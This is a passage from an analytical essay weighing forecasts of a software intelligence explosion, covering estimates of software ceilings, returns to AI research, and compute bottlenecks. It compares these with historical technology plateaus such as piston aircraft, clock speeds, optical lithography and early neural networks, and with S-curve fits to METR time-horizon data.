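Software accounts for 12 of the 23 OOMs, and that figure doesn't rest on physics. Forethought assumed that a human lifetime of learning requires about 10²⁴ FLOP and that training GPT-6 would require 10²⁹. The GPT-6 figure assumes that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's computations were as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which gives 5 of the 12 OOMs. The other 7 are the middle of a range for how far software could surpass the brain.

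The first of these numbers could easily be different. If a model trained with only 10²⁶ FLOP matched a person, computation for computation, the gap would be two OOMs instead of five, and the total would be nine instead of twelve. The ceiling would be the same, but developers would already have used up some of the room below it. The published total also varies slightly. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a companion paper from the same month, gives 13 OOMs for software in its summary and 12 in its body.

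### Multiplying up from the brain

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), which Forethought published in full that August, is the source of the range for surpassing the brain. Davidson and Houlden start from the moment when AI can do all the research at an AI company, meaning that the company could replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that training this AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP, 10,000 times the figure for a human lifetime. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the gap between AI and human learning at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

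They then list the ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in people:

| Improvement on human learning | Gain |
|---|---|
| More data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 |
| Better data, such as expert teaching | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
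| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 90 trillion, or 4 to 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought the top of this range seemed extremely high and might count some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10 OOMs. No calculation supports this reduction, which is a factor of 10,000 and so larger than the entire low estimate. Adding the gap between AI and human learning brings the total to 6 to 16 OOMs.

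The largest gain in the table also has the most explicit reasoning behind it. A brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses, and a person taking in one piece of data a second would have about 10⁹ after 30 years. If each synapse counts as a weight, the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight would call for two million times as much data. By that rule, a smaller network trained on more data could match the brain's performance with far less computation. Tamay Besiroglu calculated that this would reduce the computation by 4.5 orders of magnitude.

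But researchers derived the rule from transformers that learn to predict text, and Davidson and Houlden admit that the brain might follow a completely different one. "One piece of data a second" is a loose way to count what a person sees and hears. So the largest contribution to a supposedly general ceiling comes from applying one paradigm's scaling law to the brain, which is outside that paradigm.

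Most of the other gains are guesses. Evolution searches blindly and the genome can hold only about a billion bits, so it is reasonable to think that a better learning algorithm than the brain's exists. But neither fact implies that it would be 3 to 30 times better, and no known physical limit rules out 3,000 times. Davidson and Houlden say that the estimate involves "a fair amount of guesswork" and that some of the gains could plausibly exceed their upper figures. They also note, as a reason to think the total is too high, that nobody has seen software improve by nearly that much. The biggest documented gain they mention is 2 orders of magnitude in three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2.

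### What r measures

A ceiling determines where progress must stop, but whether progress speeds up before then depends on what Davidson and Houlden call *r*, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. They count software as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when its abilities improve by an equally useful amount.

Once AI does the research, better software means more researchers. Suppose r is 2. Doubling the total effort doubles software twice, which leaves four times as many AI researchers, and they complete the next doubling of effort sooner. If r is 0.5, doubling the effort makes software only 1.4 times better, the supply of researchers falls behind what the next improvement needs, and progress slows. The dividing line is an r of 1. The exact rule is

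next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

where p measures how much extra researchers help when they all work at once. Davidson and Houlden's middle value for p is 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 23% faster. With an r of 1.2, each doubling of software then takes 3.4% less time than the one before.

That value of 1.2 is their median estimate. They reached it by starting from image-recognition software, where Epoch AI had measured progress against the number of researchers, and making five adjustments:

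| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition software | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes each AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining count as well | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find before AI takes over | 1.2 |

The adjustments nearly triple the measured value and then cut it by more than two-thirds, so the result depends more on judgement than on the original data. The cut from 3 to 1.7 allows for scale-dependent algorithms. The last cut assumes that the ceiling is 10 orders of magnitude away, so the estimate of r partly depends on the estimate of the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden give a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, about 60% of which is above 1 on a logarithmic scale.

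Thorstad argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that predictions of rapid self-improvement rest on growth assumptions that lack enough support. Davidson and Houlden seriously attempt to provide that support, but their range of outcomes includes both fizzling out and rapid acceleration, so their work doesn't fully answer him.

### Why a distant ceiling isn't enough

Research should get harder as software approaches its ceiling, so Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling.

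Progress stops accelerating when r drops below 1, which happens long before the ceiling. If r starts at r₀, it reaches 1 after software has covered a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance. For an r₀ of 1.2 that is one sixth. The table shows how many OOMs of acceleration this allows:

| Starting r | Ceiling 6 OOMs away | 11 OOMs away | 16 OOMs away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
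| 2.4 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 3.6 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

With a median r, moving the ceiling ten OOMs further away adds less than two OOMs of acceleration. If r starts at 1 or below, software progress doesn't accelerate, however distant the ceiling is. At the medians, with p at 0.3 and the ceiling 11 OOMs away, software progress peaks at no more than about a third above its starting speed. It then slows, although it may stay faster than today's for some time. This resembles a scenario that Davidson and colleagues found fairly plausible in March 2025, in which a software explosion slows after about three OOMs and further progress has to wait for better chips and more factories.

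The straight-line decline in r is a guess, and Davidson and Houlden write that it could easily be very wrong in either direction. If r stayed at 1.2 until software was within one OOM of a ceiling 11 away, the acceleration would last for ten OOMs instead of 1.8. If the remaining improvements needed enormous experiments that nobody could run, r might collapse while software was still far below the ceiling. Even if we knew the exact height of the ceiling, we wouldn't know which of these would happen.

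### What the simulations found

Davidson and Houlden ran a Monte Carlo simulation with random values for r, p, the ceiling and the *initial speed-up*, which is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research. The initial speed-up ranged from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They measured results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, and assumed that software and computation had each contributed half of that progress. Since computation stays fixed in the model, three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before.

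About 60% of the runs packed at least three years of progress into one year, and about 20% packed in ten. These results are less informative about ceilings than they look. Suppose that software simply kept improving at its initial faster speed, with no feedback and no ceiling. The range that Davidson and Houlden chose for the initial speed-up would then give almost the same probabilities for a full year:

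| Progress | Time taken | Full model | Constant initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out. Feedback matters much more for the four-month results. In 12% of the runs, ten years of progress happened in four months. No constant speed-up from the assumed range could produce that, so those runs must have combined a high r with plenty of room below the ceiling.

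The results also change with the inputs. Davidson and Houlden ran a version in which AI takes over research gradually. The simulation started at an earlier point, with a median r of 1.7 and a ceiling 9 to 19 orders of magnitude away, and the chance of ten years of progress within one year rose to 32%. They regard the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers.

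### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers learn a great deal by training models and seeing what happens. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research computation in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of its products. A software explosion would add a huge number of automated researchers but no extra chips for their experiments, so a shortage of computation could hold them back.

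How much it would do so depends on how easily thinking can replace computation. Let L be the amount of research labour, C the computation for experiments and R the useful research they produce together, all set to 1 today. Davidson and Houlden use a formula that, with the two inputs equally important, comes to

R = √(L × C)

With C fixed, more labour always helps. Replacing each researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast multiplies L by 900 and R by 30. After an allowance for researchers duplicating one another's work, Davidson and Houlden get a 15-fold speed-up. But suppose that labour and computation are harder to exchange, as in

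R = 2 / (1/L + 1/C)

Now the same 900-fold increase in labour almost doubles R, and even infinitely many researchers could only double it. Economists describe the difference with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is 1 in the first formula and 0.5 in the second. If the second formula is more accurate, there will be no large software explosion, however far away the ceiling is.

Davidson and Houlden reply that they chose a median speed-up of 8, which is below most of their estimates. They also cite five researchers who were asked about abundant AI labour, and whose direct answers imply about a tenfold speed-up in software progress. Other researchers, interviewed for the *AI 2027* scenario, thought that having a tenth of the computation would slow them by only 40%. Both groups were guessing, though, and a cut to one tenth is much milder than sharing the same chips among far more researchers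 who also work much faster.

They also lowered r from 4 to 3 to account for computation staying fixed. They didn't lower it further because they think the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so laboratories can't run many more such experiments than before, yet software has kept improving. This is a good argument against assuming that research needs ever more large experiments, but it doesn't show that a fixed number would be enough for a workforce hundreds of times larger.

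The evidence doesn't settle the matter. Davidson and Houlden cite two sceptics, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues report that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour and computation substitute for each other in AI research, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give research teams random amounts of labour and computation and compare what they achieve. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

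### Is the loop strong enough now?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, makes a different objection in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He argues that, on the best current data, the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

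Naam's chart of the loop's strength draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which gives a simple test. Take a 1% improvement in the efficiency of algorithms and follow it around the loop:

- It makes AI slightly more capable, by about 0.065 points on Epoch AI's capability index.
- More capable AI adds to the research effort. If each point adds 15%, then 0.065 points add about 1%.
- A 1% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, because both have been growing roughly threefold a year.

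The loop returns the 1% that went in when a one-point gain on the index adds 15% to research effort. If a point adds more than that, progress accelerates without extra people or chips, and if it adds less, each trip around the loop returns less than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point currently adds about 9% to productivity. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, and 9% compounded 16 times is a fourfold gain. The loop would then return about 0.6% for each 1%, so it would need to be about 1.7 times stronger to return the full 1%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that is only 2% to 4% a point,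 which would leave the loop 3.5 to 7 times too weak. This is close to Naam's range, so most of the disagreement may be about how far to trust programmers' reports of their own productivity.

These numbers are for a loop in which people still do much of the work, whereas Davidson and Houlden's r applies after AI has taken over all of it. The loop can therefore be too weak to sustain acceleration now but become strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues say the loop is getting stronger and their model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also point out that full automation wouldn't guarantee such acceleration, because the difficulty of finding ideas could grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

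Evidence from late 2026 is mixed. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a METR report which estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that recursive self-improvement sustains itself, which would require progress to keep accelerating without more chips or staff.

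Naam's follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Estimates based on capability scores were 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed for the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success. If benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness in research to that extent, a model with a higher score may add little to research effort.

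In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 models for the company Scale AI on 45 research tasks. Each score is the share of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible result that a model closes. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7%, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived. However, the scoring makes results on some tasks look worse than they should. Yi and Gosai give zero loss as an example of a best possible result, but no model can predict text with zero loss, so neither people nor AI could close the whole gap on a task scored that way.

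### Lower ceilings on the way

Davidson and Houlden treat software as one quantity with one ceiling, whereas Cunningham and colleagues split it into parts and get temporary "growth spurts" instead of a single smooth explosion. Suppose that training depends on two processes, each using half of the computation, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computation at all, training would still need half as much as before. Some parts also have low ceilings. For example, a program can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

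Speed can also have a limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) emphasises the *generation time*, the time one trip around the loop takes. Training a leading model takes about three months. If AI couldn't shorten this and each new model was ten times as efficient as the last, software would improve by four OOMs a year. This rate is extremely fast, but it would stay constant however much room was left. Progress can approach infinity within a finite time only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero, which the paper considers highly unlikely. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which developers use part of each software improvement to shorten training, and their results hardly changed.

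*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also lists several ceilings that an explosion could reach before the limits of intelligence itself, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. Davidson and Houlden's model has no such intermediate ceilings. It extrapolates smooth trends, which they say leaves out the possibilities that the current paradigm stops producing gains soon after AI takes over research, or that AI discovers a radically better one. If the current paradigm stopped producing gains after two orders of magnitude, the explosion would stop there whether the final ceiling was 6 or 16 orders of magnitude away, unless AI had found a successor by then.

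## What happened when earlier technologies reached their ceilings?

If the current AI paradigm stops producing gains, further progress will depend on a successor. With earlier technologies, the wait for a successor varied. Sometimes engineers were already building it when the old technology stalled, sometimes it took decades to arrive, and sometimes nobody paid for one. Progress often resumed on a different measure from the one that had stalled.

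### Aircraft speed

The tips of a propeller move faster than the aircraft, because they spin as well as travelling forward. When they approach the speed of sound, shock waves form on the blades and the propeller wastes more of the engine's power. In April 1939 the German pilot Fritz Wendel flew a piston-engined aircraft at 755 km/h. Fifty years later the record for such aircraft had risen only to 850 km/h.

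Jets arrived almost as soon as piston-engine aircraft reached their ceiling. The first jet aircraft flew in August 1939, and a British jet took the official speed record in November 1945 at 976 km/h. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) cites Edward Constant's history of the turbojet, which describes how engineers predicted the piston engine's limits from basic physics. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930, when propeller aircraft still had plenty of room to improve. The physical argument about the piston engine was right, and engineers treated it as a reason to look for another paradigm. Jets were better at flying fast and high, but early ones were worse in other ways. For example, German wartime jet engines often wore out within 25 hours.

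Jets later reached their own ceiling. In July 1976 the Lockheed SR-71, an American spy plane, set a speed record of about 3,530 km/h that still stands. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the record's history as three or four generations of engine, each improving until a better one replaced it. It attributes the end of the series to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop the next one.

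Faster flight was physically possible. The X-15, a rocket plane, had flown at more than 7,200 km/h in 1967, but it was launched from under the wing of a bomber, and the official speed record requires an aircraft to take off by itself. Few customers needed to go faster than the SR-71, and satellites could do much of a spy plane's work. Manufacturers improved other things instead. Today's airliners fly no faster than those of the 1960s, but they burn far less fuel per passenger.

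### Clock speed

For about thirty years, chipmakers made processors faster by shrinking transistors. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 why this worked so well. If engineers divide a transistor's dimensions and its voltage V by k, its capacitance C also falls by a factor of k, and it can switch k times as often. Its power use is proportional to C × V² × f, where f is the switching frequency, so it falls by a factor of k², as does the transistor's area. The chip therefore runs k times faster without giving off more heat per square millimetre.

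Dennard scaling ended around 2005, because manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage much. The current a transistor leaks when it is off grows exponentially as its switching voltage falls. Without lower voltages, raising clock speeds made chips hotter.

Growth in processor clock speeds slowed sharply after 2004. Intel's first microprocessor ran at up to 740 kilohertz in 1971, according to Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues in *CPU DB*. By the end of 2004, the company's fastest chip ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 5,000 times as fast. Intel (2001) expected its processors to pass 10 gigahertz in 2005 or 2006, but twenty years later the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 gigahertz, and only in short bursts.

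The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) concluded that power had become the main constraint on the performance of a single processor. The Council saw parallelism, the use of many processors at the same time, as the way forward. There was hardly any gap between the two approaches, since Intel and AMD were already selling desktop chips with two processors in 2005. Nvidia's H100 has a slower clock than Intel's best chip of 2004, but it can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by doing many calculations at once.

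The ceiling on clock speed still matters for work that has to happen in order. If a tenth of a program's running time is spent on steps that each depend on the last, even an unlimited number of processors can make it only ten times faster. This has little effect on neural networks because most of their arithmetic can easily be done in parallel. Someone who said in 2005 that processors had stopped getting faster would have been nearly right about clock speed but badly wrong about the parallel computing that AI came to need.

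### The lithography limit that kept moving

Markov's example of the 193-nanometre laser concerned one supposed limit on optical lithography, the printing of circuits with light, but experts had been predicting the end of the technique since 1977. Henderson interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry to find out why they kept getting it wrong. The predictions started from a standard formula:

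smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens, and k₁ depends on things like the optics and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. In 1977, experts took k₁ to be about 1, the largest practical NA to be 0.167 and the shortest practical wavelength to be 240 nanometres. These values gave a limit of 1.44 micrometres.

The NA value of 0.167 came partly from the machines then in use, which focused light with mirrors and could not easily go higher. It also came from manufacturers' requirement that the image stay sharp over a depth three times the smallest feature. A larger lens prints finer detail but reduces this depth, which is 0.5 × wavelength / NA². With k₁ at 1, the requirement gives an NA of 0.5/3, or 0.167.

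| Assumptions | NA | k₁ | Limit at 240 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' view in 1977 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 µm |
| Larger lenses and a shallower focus | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 µm |
| Better coatings and process control as well | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 µm |

The formula stayed the same, but the values in it changed. Nikon and Canon learned to make much larger glass lenses, and chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus no greater than the smallest feature. Better coatings and tighter process control lowered k₁ to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 or less in laboratories. Henderson argues that people in the industry had worked with the old values for so long that they mistook current performance for an absolute limit.

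By 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 micrometres, which, at the rate chips were shrinking, meant a successor would be needed within three or four years. This forecast was also wrong, by about two decades. The successor was extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by vaporising 50,000 drops of tin a second with a laser.

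*EUV lithography* (Yen) dates the first research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to the mid-1980s. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that American reviewers rejected an early proposal partly because they thought chips would "never" need features of 0.1 micrometres. After the industry took up the idea, its target dates kept slipping. In 1997 Intel and its partners hoped to have EUV in factories early in the next decade. In 2001 Intel expected manufacturing tools by 2005, and by 2004 it was aiming for 2009. Samsung and TSMC shipped the first products made with EUV in 2019. By contrast, projection scanners, an earlier generation of lithography machines, dominated the market within four years of launch, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*.

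In its mid-1990s roadmap, the industry warned that chips would fall behind Moore's law without a new lithography technology by 2005. Chips kept pace because engineers found ways to print finer patterns with the old light, such as exposing each layer several times. According to VerWey, this success made EUV less urgent, so progress in the old paradigm helped delay its successor. At first, EUV mainly saved work. ASML, the only company that makes EUV machines, estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 without it.

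### Two stalls inside AI

Neural networks had an early ceiling that mathematicians could prove. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such single-layer networks could not compute some simple functions efficiently, or at all. The usual example is "exclusive or", which should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on:

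- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so t is at least 0.
- With one input on, the output must be 1, so each weight is greater than t.
- With both inputs on, the total is then more than 2t, and so more than t. The output is 1, but it should be 0.

No choice of weights lets a single layer detect "A or B, but not both". Adding a second layer solves the problem, because one unit can detect "A or B", another can detect "A and B", and a third can subtract the second result from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that more layers were possible, but their "intuitive judgment" was that extending their analysis to such networks would be "sterile". Their theorem about one layer was an absolute limit and still holds, but their pessimism about what would come next was a guess.

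How long the gap lasted depends on what counts as the successor. In 1986, 17 years after the book, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that *backpropagation*, which works backwards through a network to find how each weight contributed to an error, could train several layers. But other methods outperformed neural networks on many tasks until 2012, 43 years after the book, when a network now called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Seppo Linnainmaa had published the mathematics behind backpropagation in 1970, so researchers needed data and cheap computation as well as an idea. AlexNet ran on two GPUs, parallel chips of a kind that kept improving after clock speeds stalled.

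Speech recognition had a shorter stall. The standard systems of the 2000s used a *hidden Markov model* to represent the order of sounds in speech, and sets of bell curves called Gaussian mixtures to judge which sound each snippet of audio contained. Their error rates on recorded telephone conversations had improved greatly in the 1990s but changed much less in the following decade. Then researchers replaced the Gaussian mixtures with deep neural networks. In a 2012 review, Hinton and colleagues reported that the switch reduced the share of wrong words on one test from 23.6% to 16.1%, with the same 309 hours of training speech. By 2016, a Microsoft system had an error rate of about 6%, roughly the same as professional transcribers.

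This is the clearest example here of a successor that beat the old method on the old method's own measure. But the old ceiling was less fixed than it looked. With 2,000 hours of training speech, the Gaussian system's error rate fell to 17.1%, almost as low as the neural network's. The successor was also an old idea. Researchers had combined neural networks with hidden Markov models since around 1990 without displacing the standard approach, and anyone who judged the idea by its results in 1995 would have called it a dead end.

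### Do AI winters show up in the results?

An *AI winter* is a period when funding for AI and interest in it collapse. People often date the two main ones to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. Some forecasters see them as proof that AI can stall for years between one S-curve and the next, since nothing guarantees that a new method will arrive on time. Others, whose best example is computer chess, point out that the winters are hard to find in data on what AI could do.

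Chess ratings measure players on a common scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75%. In 1967 the program Mac Hack played at about 1,500, the level of an ordinary club player. The best programs were near 2,000 by 1977, and in 1983 Belle became the first to earn the title of master, with a rating of about 2,250. In 1997, during the second AI winter, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2,800. Between these milestones, the best programs gained roughly 40 to 50 points a year. Four data points can't reveal a slowdown of a year or two, but they show no sign of a decade without progress.

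Chess was unusually well protected from funding cuts, though, because the leading programs searched through possible moves. Faster chips let them look further ahead, and chips kept improving through both AI winters. Chess shows that progress can continue despite a fall in funding when the existing method still benefits from better hardware. It doesn't show that a new method will arrive when the old one stalls, because chess programs didn't need a new method. Neural networks needed new methods and far more computation, and they struggled much more after 1969.

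Speech recognition is an awkward case for both sides. Its slow decade came mostly after the second AI winter had ended. A winter is a drop in funding and enthusiasm, which is poor evidence of a technical ceiling unless performance on a specific task also flattened.

### What the systematic studies found

A few researchers have compared many products or technologies instead of picking famous ones. *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (Christensen, 1992) examines the disk-drive industry, including the heads that read and write data. Manufacturers could keep improving the old ferrite heads or switch to thin-film ones, and they disagreed about when ferrite would reach its limit. IBM introduced thin-film heads in 1979, while Hitachi and Fujitsu kept improving ferrite heads for years and stored data much more densely with them than IBM had.

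Since all these firms faced the same physics, their engineers' beliefs about the limit must have reflected something other than physics. Henderson reports that Christensen concluded disk-drive technology was too complex to forecast accurately. A firm's prediction could also be self-fulfilling, because managers who believed a technology was nearly exhausted moved money to its rival. The disk-drive study covers one industry, but optical lithography followed a similar pattern.

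In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the S-curve on 14 technologies from four markets. They found that performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump, rather than follow a single S-curve. The usual picture also has a new technology start below the old one and overtake it once, but rival technologies sometimes crossed several times and sometimes never. In later work, Sood and Tellis give the example of gas-discharge lamps, which fell behind arc-discharge lamps and then regained the lead after almost 20 years with little improvement. An observer in the middle of that period could easily have mistaken the plateau for a ceiling.

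Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, extended the data to 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, batteries, printers and computer memory. For each year, they recorded the performance of the best product on sale, such as a lamp's light output per watt. They then fitted several models to the earlier data and used them to predict the last five years. The errors below are medians on a logarithmic scale, for the simplest version of each model:

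| Model | Median error |
|---|---|
| Exponential growth, as in Moore's law | 0.45 |
| Three kinds of S-curve | 0.27–0.31 |
| No improvement at all | 0.24 |
| Flat periods with sudden steps | 0.20 |

Predicting no change beat both exponential growth and the S-curves. Technology had not necessarily stopped improving, since five years is short compared with many of the flat periods. The researchers' own step model did best, and its error fell to 0.13 when they added information such as the number of competing technologies.

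The same model estimates the average time between improvements for each technology, which ranges from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to almost 20 years for incandescent lamps. Newer technologies tend to have shorter gaps. The median is about four and a half years, and four of the 25 technologies average more than ten. A plateau of four or five years is therefore weak evidence that a technology has reached its limit.

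These are waits for a better product *within* a technology, however small the improvement, so they do not measure how long a field waits for a successor. The study also does not estimate how often successors arrive. Sood and Tellis (2014), in *Demystifying Disruption*, come closer to that question with data on seven markets over several decades, and describe the chances of being disrupted as "rather low". But disruption can threaten companies that are doing well, so its frequency is not the rate at which stalled fields recover.

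### The successors that failed

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often stalled fields find a successor technology, because people remember the technologies that rescued a field and forget most of those that didn't. Suppose that 100 fields stall and 30 of them find a successor. If historians write about 90% of the rescues and 10% of the failures, readers will hear of 27 rescues and 7 failures, and will conclude that a stalled field has about a 79% chance of finding a successor instead of 30%.

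In lithography, one technology succeeded while others failed. The engineer Fabian Pease recalls that researchers used electron beams to draw lines less than 100 nanometres wide in 1960 and made a 10-nanometre feature three years later. In the 1970s and 1980s, several chipmakers spent many millions of dollars on electron-beam and X-ray lithography because both could print finer detail than light. IBM alone invested over a billion dollars in X-ray lithography. Neither technology replaced light in mass production. Pease concludes that a new technology has to be ten times better than an established one to replace it.

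The established technology also kept improving. Engineers designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994, according to Henderson, an X-ray machine had to reach about 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying. The successor would have been good enough when experts expected the old method to fail, but it no longer was by the time it was ready.

Industry experts had trouble predicting which technology would succeed. In 1997 a task force of American chipmakers ranked EUV fourth among the candidates, behind X-rays, electron beams and ion beams. Canon gave up on X-rays in 2001, and Nikon stopped trying to sell an electron-beam system in 2005. That year, VerWey reports, a keynote speaker predicted that "no one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV". Nikon also left EUV in 2011, leaving only ASML. In 2012 three of ASML's customers agreed to help pay for further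 work on EUV in exchange for shares in the company. If ASML had also given up, people might now cite EUV as another expensive failure.

Selective memory can also make ceilings look firmer than they were. When an old technology passes its predicted limit without stalling, nothing dramatic happens for people to remember. Henderson cites work by James Utterback and Linsu Kim on gas lighting, which improved so much in response to electric light that it nearly bankrupted Edison's young company. Most people know only that electric light won. Henderson also points out that if X-rays or electron beams had replaced optical lithography on schedule in the 1980s, historians could have attributed the change to a physical limit that anyone could have calculated in advance.

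## Can a progress curve reveal its ceiling or date the next method?

Historians can tell when piston-engined aircraft stopped getting faster because they can see the whole curve. Forecasters can see AI's progress curve only up to today. Some have tried to infer from its shape where it will flatten, and others have used the age of the current methods to estimate when a successor will arrive.

### An S-curve through 15 models

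METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, timed on human experts, at which the model succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks are in software. METR found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026; also titled *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*) later fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons and found that growth had already passed its fastest point.

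Ge and colleagues took 15 models that led the field when they came out, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. The estimated turning point, where growth starts to slow, is 6 June 2025. A curve of this kind is at half its ceiling at the turning point, so doubling its value there roughly estimates the ceiling. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's figures of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve was therefore at about 1 hour 40 minutes in early June, and its ceiling was about 3 hours 20 minutes.

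The curve seemed to fit much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't fair, because they chose their curve to minimise this error, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. On a logarithmic scale, predicting ten seconds for a model with a one-second horizon is as bad as predicting 20 hours for a model with a two-hour horizon. Measured in minutes, the first error is negligible, so the newest models determine almost the whole shape of the curve. Only three of the 15 models came out after 6 June 2025, so only three data points supported a slowdown.

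The paper also offers a reason why growth might be about to end, by splitting ability into two parts:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability comes mainly from pretraining, and reasoning ability comes mainly from later training on chains of thought. Each follows its own S-curve. The fit put the turning point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, pretraining began to add less about when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and reasoning then kept total ability growing.

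Ge and colleagues prove a more general result about abilities that are the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points. At first every factor is growing, so the total grows exponentially. Each turning point then removes one factor's contribution to the growth rate. With three factors, the rate falls from about three units to two, then to one, and to zero after the last turning point. But the number of factors is an assumption. A model with two factors has to flatten after the second one does, whatever the data look like, and predicting whether somebody will add a third is the same problem as predicting the next method. Ge and colleagues write that in their model, "unless significant breakthroughs happen, progress will plateau", and they leave the chance of a breakthrough for others to judge.

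Ge and colleagues also tested their curves on the same few models they had fitted them to, used more adjustable parameters than METR did, and had no independent evidence that the two parts multiply. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say their aim was to show how fragile the forecasts are.

### What METR measured next

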